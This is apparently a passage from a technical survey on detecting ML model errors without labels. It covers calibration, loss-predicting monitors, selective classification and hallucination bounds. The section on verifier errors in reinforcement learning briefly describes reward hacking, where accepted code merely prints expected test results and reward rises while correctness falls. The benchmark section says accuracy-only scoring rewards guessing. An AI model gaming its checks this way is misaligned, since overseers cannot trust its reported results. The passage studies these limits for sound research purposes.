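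More photographs would not expose this mistake. If foxes and dogs are equally common among the shared errors too, three independent classifiers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.83 and 0.74 would produce every combination of answers exactly as often as the classifiers that share errors. This is another pair of worlds with the same observations. A fourth classifier may help, because four accuracies must then explain six products, and a poor fit would show that something is wrong. But a good fit would not show that the classifiers are independent, since four copies of the same classifier also fit perfectly.

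Experiments suggest that shared errors matter in practice. Garg and colleagues compare their method with one that trains the same kind of network twice, with different random choices, and uses the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree as the estimated error rate. On the photographs of unfamiliar subgroups, this estimate was off by 21 to 30 points on average. Two networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes about a breed missing from that data.

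Chen and colleagues try to train a group of comparison models that disagree with the classifier where it is wrong. They flag each of the classifier's answers that too few of these models share, give the flagged inputs provisional labels that differ from the classifier's answers, train a new group partly on these labels, and repeat. The provisional labels can be wrong, because they only have to keep the new models from agreeing with the classifier on those inputs. The share of unflagged answers is the estimated accuracy, and the flagged answers are the suspected errors.

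Chen and colleagues guarantee good results if the additional models are nearly always right where the classifier is right, mostly disagree with the answers already flagged, and are either right or disagree with one another on the classifier's remaining errors. For example, suppose the additional models err 2% of the time where the classifier is right, and the method flags an answer if fewer than 60% of them agree with it. The method then flags a right answer only if more than 40% of the models get it wrong, which can happen for at most 0.02 / 0.4 = 5% of the right answers.

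On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, one version of the method reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with existing methods. Chen and colleagues point out that their conditions contain no explicit assumption about the new data. But these conditions depend on which of the classifier's answers are wrong, so nobody can check them without labels.

The tests of the other two methods are also encouraging, though they measure different things. Jaffe and colleagues trained ten classifiers on each of five real data sets, giving every classifier its own 200 examples, and used the estimated accuracies to combine the ten answers. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, the combination was about two percentage points more accurate than an earlier method of the same type, and both were clearly better than a majority vote. These results came even though the independence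 assumption did not hold exactly. But the tests scored the combined answers, which can be good even if the estimated accuracies are somewhat off.

Platanios and colleagues did score the estimates themselves, comparing estimated with true error rates for six classifiers on more than 550,000 phrases. Summed over the six classifiers, the errors in their estimates came to 0.152 for a set of seven categories and 0.180 for a set of eleven, or about three percentage points per classifier. The best earlier methods had totals of 0.229 and 0.291. Their method also gave the most accurate estimates on two data sets without any logical constraints, so in those cases at least, the classifiers' errors differed enough for agreement to be informative.

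### Confidence and calibration

A survey with only one classifier might use the classifier's stated confidence instead. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, and calculating that average requires no labels.

It is hard to know whether the model is calibrated on the new data. Engineers can use labelled old data to adjust a model's confidence, but the adjustment may not suit the new data. In Garg and colleagues' tests, average confidence after this adjustment still differed from accuracy by 6 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet and by 22 to 30 points on unfamiliar subgroups.

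*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint, claims that a model's self-evaluation without labels "provides exactly zero information about calibration". It measures calibration by the *expected calibration error*, the distance between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over the answers. A calibrated model has an expected calibration error of 0.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, accuracy equals confidence at every level, so the calibration error is 0. In the other, accuracy exceeds confidence by *g* at every level, so the calibration error is *g*. An estimate made without labels is the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least *g*/2 in one of them.

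Wang sets *g*, the gap between accuracy and confidence, to 1 in the main case and concludes that every model has a worst-case error of at least one half. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can be 1 higher than confidence only if the model always states a confidence of 0 and is always right. The fuller proof in the appendix places the gap of 1 near a high confidence level, which is impossible. A gap of 1 in the other direction would require a model that is always certain and always wrong. The bound of one half therefore doesn't apply to ordinary models.

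The argument still works with a smaller constant. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer. Its calibration error is 0 if its accuracy is 0.8, and 0.8 if its accuracy is 0. Any estimate made without labels is off by at least 0.4 in one of these cases, and an estimate of 0.4 is never off by more. If the model's confidence varies, it could still be perfectly calibrated or always wrong, so any estimate made without labels is off by at least half the model's average confidence in one of those two cases.

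A model is unlikely to be always wrong. If there are two possible labels and we assume that the model does at least as well as chance, its accuracy is between 0.5 and 1. If its confidence is always 0.8, its calibration error is then at most 0.3, and the unavoidable error in estimating that calibration error without labels falls to 0.15. Even this weak assumption improves the guarantee considerably, although it can't replace labels.

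Wang extends the claim to language models that judge other models' answers, and states that it holds however capable the judge is. This is true if the judge has no information about the right answers, but the proof doesn't cover questions that the judge can work out for itself, such as 17 × 24. Wang does make one similar exception for access to a model's parameters, which can help if it restricts the possible calibration gaps to a simple family.

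Labels remove the fixed limit. Wang derives a typical estimation error of order (*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3) for *m* random labelled answers, where *ε* is the model's error rate and *L* limits how quickly the calibration gap can change with confidence. For a benchmark of 14,042 questions, an error rate of 15% and *L* = 1, this is about 0.02, ignoring constants. The "tax" in the title refers to the many labels needed to check very good models. A model that claims to be right 99.9% of the time but is right 99.8% of the time makes one more error per thousand answers than it claims, so detecting the difference takes on the order of a thousand labels.

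### Ranking answers by risk

Wang's own data show that confidence can be informative, since more confident answers were more likely to be right. Wang tested three language models (Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-Next-80B) on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and reports Spearman correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0.55 to 0.95. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

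Wang contrasts this with the correlation between confidence and the size of the calibration gap, which was not statistically significant for two of the three models. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because the analysis compares groups of answers sorted by confidence, and there are sometimes very few groups. One reported MMLU correlation is −0.50 with a *p*-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give. The main text and the appendix also give different correlations for the same benchmark. Even a true lack of correlation wouldn't test the theorem. If a model were overconfident by exactly ten points at every confidence level, confidence would not predict the size of the gap, but anyone who knew the size could still correct for it.

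The first correlation doesn't contradict the theorem either, because ranking answers by risk is a different task from estimating how many are wrong. A common measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random error is ranked as riskier than a random right answer. A ranking no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. If we halve every confidence score of a calibrated model, the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same, but the average confidence is half the accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

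A ranger who has time to check 100 of the 1,000 photographs can use a good ranking to choose the ones most likely to be misclassified. The organizers need the error rate to decide whether the classifier is good enough to use in the new forest at all.

Without labels or assumptions, no method can guarantee success at either task. Suppose we know that 250 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and take any ranking of the answers. Across all possible placements of the 250 errors, each answer is wrong equally often, so the ranking's average AUROC is 0.5. At least one placement therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5 or less.

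Usefully ranking a model's answers by how likely they are to be right requires a weaker assumption than usefully estimating its error rate. Suppose the model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 500 with a confidence of 0.6, and we assume only that the more confident answers are right more often. Ranking by confidence is then better than chance, but the number of errors is still unknown. The model could be right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, which gives 250 errors, or on 50% and 20%, which gives 650. A shift that makes every photograph harder to classify by a similar amount can leave the ranking almost unchanged while making the stated confidence badly wrong.

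This may be why confidence often helps find errors even when it is a poor guide to how many there are. But Wang could measure the relationship between confidence and accuracy only because MMLU has an answer key. On new data without labels, the survey would have to assume that the relationship still holds.

### Automatic checks that accept wrong answers

Sometimes a model receives a verdict on every answer during training, but the verdicts are not fully reliable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks the model's responses, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. For example, the verifier might run the model's code against a set of tests and accept faulty code because none of the tests reveals the fault.

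Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this can't be detected from the training record, even if the record includes all the prompts, responses and verdicts as well as the model's parameters. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so any response it rejects is wrong. If 60% of a model's programs pass the tests, then at most 60% are correct. But the record has the same distribution whether all of the accepted programs are correct or half of them are faulty, because training uses only the verdicts, not whether the programs are actually correct. Any monitor that relies on the record alone therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases.

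Learning that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Moya and colleagues show that for any accepted response, a monitor errs with probability at least one half under some assignment of correctness that fits the record. They also prove that no adjustment to training based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. If we swap which accepted responses are correct and which are wrong, the record stays the same, but an adjustment that helped before the swap then does harm.

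These guarantees must hold for every assignment that fits the verdicts, including very implausible ones. Knowledge of the task that the verdicts don't contain can rule out some of these assignments. For example, someone who knows what a program is meant to do can often see that it merely prints the expected test results, and can rule out the assignments that count it as correct. Audits also rule out assignments, by revealing whether particular accepted responses are correct.

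Moya and colleagues use audits of some responses to correct the training process. If the correction outweighs the verifier's mistaken rewards, it makes errors that the verifier accepts less likely and correct responses more likely. In their experiment with a language model, ordinary training increased the verifier's reward while correctness fell, and the correction reversed that trend.

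## Predicting a model's loss better than its own confidence does

The labels from an audit can also be used to train a monitor, a second program that predicts where a model will go wrong. The model's confidence is already such a prediction. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a monitor can improve on it only if the model's probabilities are wrong for some group of inputs that the monitor can recognise. Anyone who finds such a group can correct the probabilities, which removes the monitor's advantage.

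### The loss that a probability implies

Suppose the survey's classifier gives each photograph a probability *p* that the animal is a fox. Once a ranger has identified the animal, a *loss* measures how far off *p* was. The squared loss is (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 for a fox and 0 for a dog. If *p* is 0.8, the loss is 0.04 for a fox and 0.64 for a dog.

Squared loss is *proper*, which means stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. The plain distance between *y* and *p* is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of a fox is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected distance of 0.32, but stating 1 gives only 0.2.

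If the classifier's probability of 0.8 is right, its expected squared loss is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

This is the model's *self-estimate*. For squared loss it always equals *p*(1 − *p*), so anyone can calculate it from the model's output.

The monitor learns from labelled photographs to predict the model's loss on new ones. Its *advantage* is the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the monitor's prediction, with both errors measured against the actual loss. A positive advantage means that the monitor predicts the loss better than the model's confidence does. The monitor's prediction gives a graded answer to whether a particular output is wrong. For example, it can indicate that photograph 417 is riskier than most, but it cannot identify the animal in it as a dog.

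### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose the classifier gives every photograph a 0.8 probability of showing a fox. Half the photographs come from the north of the forest, where 90% of the animals are foxes, and half from the south, where 70% are. Overall, 80% are foxes, so the classifier is calibrated. But its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10 in the north and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22 in the south. The self-estimate of 0.16 is right on average but off by 0.06 in each half.

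A monitor without access to the photographs' location can't do better than predicting a loss of 0.16 for every photograph. A monitor with access can learn to predict 0.10 or 0.22 depending on the location, which gives it an advantage of 0.06² = 0.0036, only about 6% of the self-estimate's mean squared error of 0.0576. Most of that error remains because the loss on any one photograph is either 0.04 or 0.64, and the location doesn't determine which.

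The monitor's predictions also show how to repair the classifier. If the true chance of a fox is *q*, the expected loss at *p* = 0.8 is 0.64 − 0.6*q*, so a loss of 0.10 means *q* is 0.9 and a loss of 0.22 means *q* is 0.7. If the classifier gives these probabilities instead, its self-estimates become 0.09 and 0.21, both correct, and the monitor has no advantage. The average loss falls from 0.16 to 0.15.

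However, the repaired classifier still assigns a higher probability to fox than to dog in every photograph. If it has to choose a label, it makes the same errors as before, on 20% of the photographs. The repair only makes its confidence more informative, so a ranger with limited time would know to check the south first.

A predicted loss can be high even when the model has no fault. Of the 0.22 in the south, 0.21 would remain even if the classifier gave the right probability, because the animals there are hard to predict. The other 0.01 comes from the classifier's mistake. This difference matters to engineers who use predicted losses to decide where to collect more training data, because more data of the same kind can reduce only the loss that comes from the classifier's mistake.

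### Why an advantage implies a calibration failure

For squared loss, the actual loss differs from the self-estimate by

(*y* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The first factor on the right is the error in the probability, and the second depends only on *p*. Every proper loss has a similar formula, with its own second factor. Predicting how the loss will differ from the self-estimate therefore means predicting how the label will differ from the model's probability. In the south, the average loss is 0.06 higher than the self-estimate. Since 1 − 2*p* is −0.6, the share of foxes must be 0.1 lower than the classifier's probability.

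A model is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated overall and within every subgroup in a specified collection. Gollakota and colleagues measure violations by giving each input a weight between −1 and 1 and averaging the weight times (*y* − *p*). The size of the violation is the largest absolute value of this average over all permitted weightings. In the example, the average is 0 when every photograph has weight 1, but 0.1 when northern photographs have weight 1 and southern ones have weight −1, which reveals the failure.

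The proof that an advantage implies a violation takes a few lines. Let *r* be the actual loss minus the self-estimate, and *d* the monitor's prediction minus the self-estimate. The advantage is the average of

*r*² − (*r* − *d*)² = 2*rd* − *d*².

If the advantage is *a*, the average of *rd* is at least *a*/2. Since *r* = (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), the weight *d*(1 − 2*p*) gives a violation of at least *a*/2.

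For the converse, suppose that some *d* between −1 and 1 makes the average of *rd* equal to a positive number *b*. A monitor that adds *bd* to the self-estimate then has an advantage of at least 2*b*² − *b*² = *b*². In the example, setting *d* to −1 in the north and 1 in the south makes *b* equal to 0.06. Adding *bd* to the self-estimate of 0.16 then gives the correct predictions of 0.10 and 0.22.

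Gollakota and colleagues combine the two halves into a theorem about any class *F* of monitors:

½ × (largest advantage in *F*) ≤ violation ≤ √(largest advantage in *F*′).

The violation here uses weights built from the monitors in *F*, as in the proof, and *F*′ extends *F* with mixtures of each monitor and the self-estimate. Finding a monitor that beats the model's confidence is therefore about as hard as finding a group for which the model's probabilities are wrong. Because of the square root, a violation of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001, so small failures may be hard to find this way.

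The self-estimate also helps when several people use the same model, because it can be computed for any loss directly from *p*. A user who minds missing a fox more than mislabelling a dog would choose a different loss, and might otherwise need a different monitor. Gollakota and colleagues prove that one can train a single model whose self-estimates come close to the best monitor in a given class for infinitely many proper losses at once, provided the losses don't change too abruptly with *p*. The training requires labels and an algorithm that can find monitors in the class that correlate with the model's errors.

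### Three levels of access

The theorem applies to monitors with different amounts of information, and the matching kind of calibration failure depends on what the monitor can use.

At the lowest level, the monitor sees only the model's prediction. It can predict the loss better than the model does only if the model isn't calibrated in the ordinary sense. If only 60% of the animals are foxes when the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, the true expected loss is 0.28, and the monitor can learn to replace the model's estimate of 0.16 with 0.28 without looking at a photograph.

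A monitor that also has the input features can exploit failures of multicalibration. The north and south of the forest are an example if location is one of the classifier's features.

At the highest level, the monitor also has a *representation* of the input, a list of numbers that summarises it. An internal representation comes from the model itself, such as the values in the last layers of a neural network. Probes on language models also use such values. A powerful enough monitor could compute everything in an internal representation from the input, but having it can help a simple monitor. An external representation comes from another model or a human expert, and may contain information that can't be computed from the input.

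External information can make a monitor useful even if the model has done as well as it could. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network that screens X-rays. A hospital that uses it may also have the patients' medical histories, and a simple rule based on these might reveal errors that no analysis of the X-rays could. If the fox classifier receives only a photograph that gives no clue to where it was taken, 0.8 is the best probability it can give, but a monitor with a map of the cameras still has an advantage of 0.0036. Such a monitor isn't strictly self-monitoring, because it uses information that the model doesn't have.

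### Networks that predict their own loss

Some neural networks have two outputs, or *heads*, that use the same internal representation. One gives the answer, and the other predicts the loss on that answer. Gollakota and colleagues point out that if the loss head predicts the loss substantially better than the self-estimate does, the answer head can't be optimal. If the loss head has learned that the south is riskier than the north, the answer head could have used the same information to lower its probability in the south from 0.8 to 0.7.

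A well-trained classifier's loss head should therefore predict its loss only slightly better than its confidence does. The loss head may still have been useful during training if it helped the network find groups that the answer head was treating wrongly. It can also be useful when the model's output doesn't imply an estimate of its own loss. For example, Segment Anything traces the outlines of objects in images and has a component that predicts how accurate each outline is.

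### The blind spot at 0.5

A monitor can fail to predict a model's loss better than the model's own confidence does, even when the model is useless. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph a probability of 0.5 of showing a fox rather than a dog. Its squared loss is 0.25 whichever animal appears. The loss estimated from its own confidence is also 0.25, so no monitor can improve on that estimate. This is true even if every photograph shows a fox and a classifier that always predicted "fox" would have zero loss.

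This happens because the formula for the difference between loss and self-estimate contains the factor 1 − 2*p*, which is 0 at *p* = 0.5. The factor is also small at nearby probabilities, which weakens the test there. If the classifier gives 0.6 everywhere and the true shares in the two halves are 0.7 and 0.5, its probabilities are off by ten points in each half, as before. But the best monitor's advantage is only (0.1 × 0.2)² = 0.0004, a ninth of what it was at 0.8.

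Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several losses that have different blind spots. Squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, would be a poor pair because both have their blind spot at 0.5. Counting wrong answers works better. If the classifier answers "fox" whenever *p* is at least 0.5, a probability of 0.5 implies that half the answers are wrong. In a forest with only foxes, none of the answers are wrong, so a monitor with labels would soon detect the difference.

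### Tests on banking data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two standard data sets, one about credit default and one about bank marketing. They trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. They also trained four kinds of monitor to predict the classifier's squared loss from the input features and the classifier's probability. To measure multicalibration, they defined 13 subgroups in the first data set and 15 in the second, by features such as occupation, education and gender. They then took the largest calibration error in any subgroup, using a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

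For all four kinds of monitor, the advantage tended to be larger for classifiers with a larger worst-group error. Gollakota and colleagues then looked at each subgroup separately, using only neural-network monitors. For naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall, the advantage was clearly larger in subgroups with larger calibration errors. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible in every subgroup.

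The theorem predicts a positive relationship, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary regression software will find the advantage from a limited number of labels. The experiments suggest that it often can. They also show that the relationship holds under a different measure, calibration error in a fixed list of subgroups, instead of the violation in the theorem. But both data sets are tables with meaningful columns, and the relevant groups may be harder to find in photographs or text.

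### When a monitor finds nothing

If a monitor can't predict a model's loss better than the model's own confidence does, the confidence may already reflect everything that the available information reveals about the risk of error. This is true of the repaired classifier, which still mislabels 20% of the animals. A monitor's failure therefore doesn't show that the model's confidence is uninformative.

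The model may still be flawed even if a monitor fails to predict its loss better than its own confidence does. The monitor may have had too few labels, its class may be too simple to recognise the groups that matter, or the model's probabilities may lie close to the blind spot. The theorem covers only the monitors in the chosen class.

The result also depends on labels. Consider a second world in which the north has 70% foxes and the south 90%. As in the two-world argument, a monitor without labels makes the same predictions in both worlds. If it predicts 0.10 for the north and 0.22 for the south, its advantage is 0.0036 in the first world and −0.0108 in the second. If a monitor's predictions differ from the self-estimate by *d*, its average advantage over the two worlds is minus the average of *d*², which is never positive. To guarantee an advantage without labels, one would need an assumption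 that rules out one of the worlds, as with estimates of accuracy and calibration.

Labels for a random sample from each half would show which world the survey is in, but the sample has to come from the forest where the survey will use the monitor. If a monitor was trained in the first world and the survey then moved to a forest like the second, the monitor would predict the model's loss worse than the model's own confidence does.

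### Ranking errors in classifiers that abstain

A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low depends on that confidence to rank its answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with one that ranks perfectly, accepting every right answer before any wrong one. If 80% of a classifier's answers are right, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy at any coverage (the share of answers accepted) up to 80%. At 90% coverage, the accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

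They attribute the shortfall from this ideal to five sources: labels that the input doesn't determine, a model too limited to capture the true pattern, ranking error, sampling noise, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift. The *ranking error* at a given coverage is the accuracy the classifier would have if it accepted the answers most likely to be right, minus its accuracy on the answers it does accept.

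Suppose the fox classifier, which gives 0.8 everywhere, must pick half of the photographs to classify. Its confidence scores are all tied, so it can only pick at random, and its accuracy is 80%. Picking the photographs from the north would raise its accuracy to 90%, so the ranking error is ten percentage points. Accuracy would still be ten points short of 100%, because one in ten animals in the north is a dog and the classifier cannot tell which.

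Rabanser and Papernot stress that an adjustment that improves calibration but preserves the order of the confidence scores can't reduce ranking error. The most common adjustment, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can change the order only when there are more than two labels, and even then the effect is usually small. In one of their examples with three labels, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, and dividing the raw scores by 3 reverses their order by changing the confidences to 0.411 and 0.428.

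In their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can change the order substantially, because the networks' outputs may differ on one photograph and match on another, even when a single network would score both the same.

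Rabanser and Papernot also use the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues to connect ranking error with loss prediction. They claim that if the best monitor's advantage in predicting wrong answers is *a*, the ranking error is at most √(2*a*) at every coverage level. The proof omits a factor of 1/coverage, and the claim fails at low coverage. Suppose a classifier gives 990 answers with 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives ten more with 100% confidence and gets them all wrong. If nothing distinguishes the errors among the 990, the best monitor has an advantage of 0.01, so the claimed limit is about 0.14. But at 1% coverage the classifier accepts only the ten answers it gave with 100% confidence. Its accuracy is 0 when it could have been 90%, so the ranking error is 0.9.

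A small advantage therefore limits ranking errors reasonably well when a classifier answers most of its inputs, but it provides little information about the classifier's few most confident answers. Those answers may matter most to a user who has set a strict threshold for safety.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the connection by training networks on 80% of the training images and using the rest to train a small monitor, which took 512 internal features of the network as input. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the monitor's advantage over the network's confidence hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but not for the averaged networks. On car photographs, it grew even more for ordinary networks, and of four methods, only averaging consistently prevented the growth.

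They conclude that confidence is practically optimal wherever the monitor can't improve on it. But their plots show how much the monitor's advantage has changed since the first round of training, so a line near zero could also mean that the monitor had a steady advantage throughout. The monitor's growing advantage on ordinary networks is better evidence, because it suggests that their internal features came to contain information about errors that their confidence didn't reflect.

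## How generating false statements relates to judging them

Most of the theorems often cited as proof that language models must hallucinate concern a model's error rate, not whether a monitor can find the errors afterwards. Whether a model makes many errors or few, it could detect all of them or none.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study models after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They assume favourable conditions, in which the documents are independent random draws, each containing at most one fact and no falsehoods. But the facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that knowing some of them gives no clue about the rest. Birthdays, unlike sums, are arbitrary in this sense.

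These results also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is as common in the model's output as in real text. This sense of calibration compares the model's output with real text, rather than its confidence with its accuracy. A calibrated model therefore can't state only facts it has seen. If a fifth of all statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday is missing from the training data, about a fifth of the model's statements about birthdays will be guesses about such people.

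Alan Turing devised a way to estimate that share without any new text. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, divided by the total number of statements. If one statement is removed at random, the remaining data lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. The estimate is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen statement is new to the rest of the data.

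Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these give a birthday for someone whose birthday is stated nowhere else. About 20% of the model's statements about birthdays will then be guesses, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong, so about 19.9% of the statements will be false. These errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The model may correctly reproduce all 20 million birthdays that appeared once.

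Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with 99% probability if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For *n* training documents, it is

hallucination rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√*n*.

The third term is tiny for lunches, because there are far more false combinations of person, dish and place than true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, so this version of the bound gives no information about the 20% example.

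Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that does. With *N* training statements and 364 wrong dates for each person, the error rate is at least

one-off share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

again with 99% probability, where *δ* measures miscalibration. For 100 million statements and a one-off share of 20%, this is about 18% minus *δ*. They also show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact.

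The bound does not predict errors about national capitals, which appear in the data many times. Models have been notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though authors and libraries repeat the real ones. Something other than facts that appear only once in the data must cause those errors.

A model can still detect its own guesses. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates when it has learned nothing about a person, and puts nearly all of it on one date when it has learned the person's birthday. A monitor that flags every birthday with a probability below 1% catches all the guesses, and only one flag in 365 is a false alarm. Kalai and Vempala likewise regard their result as consistent with experiments in which language models recognise their own hallucinations.

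### Turning a generator into a judge

Kalai and colleagues derive the one-off bound from a more general result about errors of any kind. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text contains only valid statements. The model assigns every statement a probability, and its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it assigns to *E*.

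We can use these probabilities to judge statements, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejecting it otherwise. To test this judge, we give it a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked evenly from *E*. If *j* is the share of statements it misjudges, then

*err* ≥ 2*j* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the accepted statements' total probability in the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

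For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are false, so the judge accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364 and therefore rejects every date. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the valid one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate *j* is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so *δ* is 0. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 363/364 for the dates the model generates, and the actual rate is 364/365.

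The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each accepted falsehood makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model outputs it with probability above 1/|*E*|, so accepted falsehoods add at least twice as much to *err* as to *j*.

Rejected truths have total training probability *b* and add *b*/2 to *j*. The model gives rejected statements a total probability of at least *b* − *δ*. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this belongs to truths, because there are at most |*V*| rejected truths and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − *δ* − |*V*|/|*E*|, belongs to falsehoods. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

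Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If accepted statements make up 80% of the training text but only 70% of the model's output, the model would predict the text better if it raised their probabilities, so training has not finished. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* is exactly the rate at which this adjustment would change the standard training loss. They also cite tests in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training, but those tests measured its confidence on multiple-choice questions, not *δ*.

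### What the inequality leaves open

If the judge is poor and *δ* is small, the model must make errors, but a model with a good judge can still make many. Suppose there are 1,000 truths and a million falsehoods, and the training text contains only the truths, each equally often. A model gives half its probability to one falsehood and spreads the other half evenly over the truths. The judge accepts all the truths and rejects all but one of the falsehoods. Half of the model's outputs are therefore false, even though the judge misjudges only one in two million test statements and *δ* is 0.

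This judge is also useless as a monitor because it accepts everything the model outputs. It would even rank the model's most frequent falsehood as the most trustworthy statement. The inequality concerns a judge's performance on random falsehoods, whereas a monitor has to catch the falsehoods its model produces.

A good monitor is still possible when the judge is poor, because the judge uses only the model's own probabilities and a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues describe a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". It bases the next word only on "out of", so it can't tell the sentences apart and is wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. But a program that compares the pronouns at the two ends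 of the sentence would find all of these errors without external feedback.

Counting letters is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and found the single D. The error did not come from a missing fact, and a second pass that spells out the word is enough to expose it.

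The inequality is compatible with the results on learning in the limit, where generating true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. Generation can be easier there because the generator may pick a safe part of the truth and leave out the rest. A calibrated model can't do this because it has to imitate the whole language, including facts it has no way of knowing.

### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

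A model can avoid errors by not imitating its training text. Suppose it always answers "I don't know" when asked for the unknown birthday, and we count this as valid. If the training text always gives a date, the judge accepts an answer that has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the text. Then *δ* is 1, and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models fresh from pretraining. A program that answers using a calculator and a database of checked answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives the same reason. The program is badly calibrated as an imitator of text, but it could still state its confidence in each answer accurately.

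Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If half the texts about obscure people say their birthday is unknown and half give a date, a calibrated model abstains half the time and guesses the other half.

To be both useful and free of errors, a model has to abstain on the right questions, like a classifier that answers only when it is certain. The inequality does not determine whether a model can do this.

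### Tests that reward guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to teach this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that models consistently overestimate their chance of being right.

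*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. So o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though it made far more errors.

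When the prompt stated that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right. If its answers to the questions it had answered before stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the questions it had previously skipped right, compared with 43% of the others. So its abstentions contained information about its errors, although more than half of the answers it originally gave were wrong.

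The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average.

To test whether scoring affects which methods look good, Kalai and colleagues gave four models a simple form of self-monitoring. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the final answer was "I don't know". The published scores imply the following results when the prompt didn't mention scoring:

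| Model | Right answers, without → with check | Wrong answers, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
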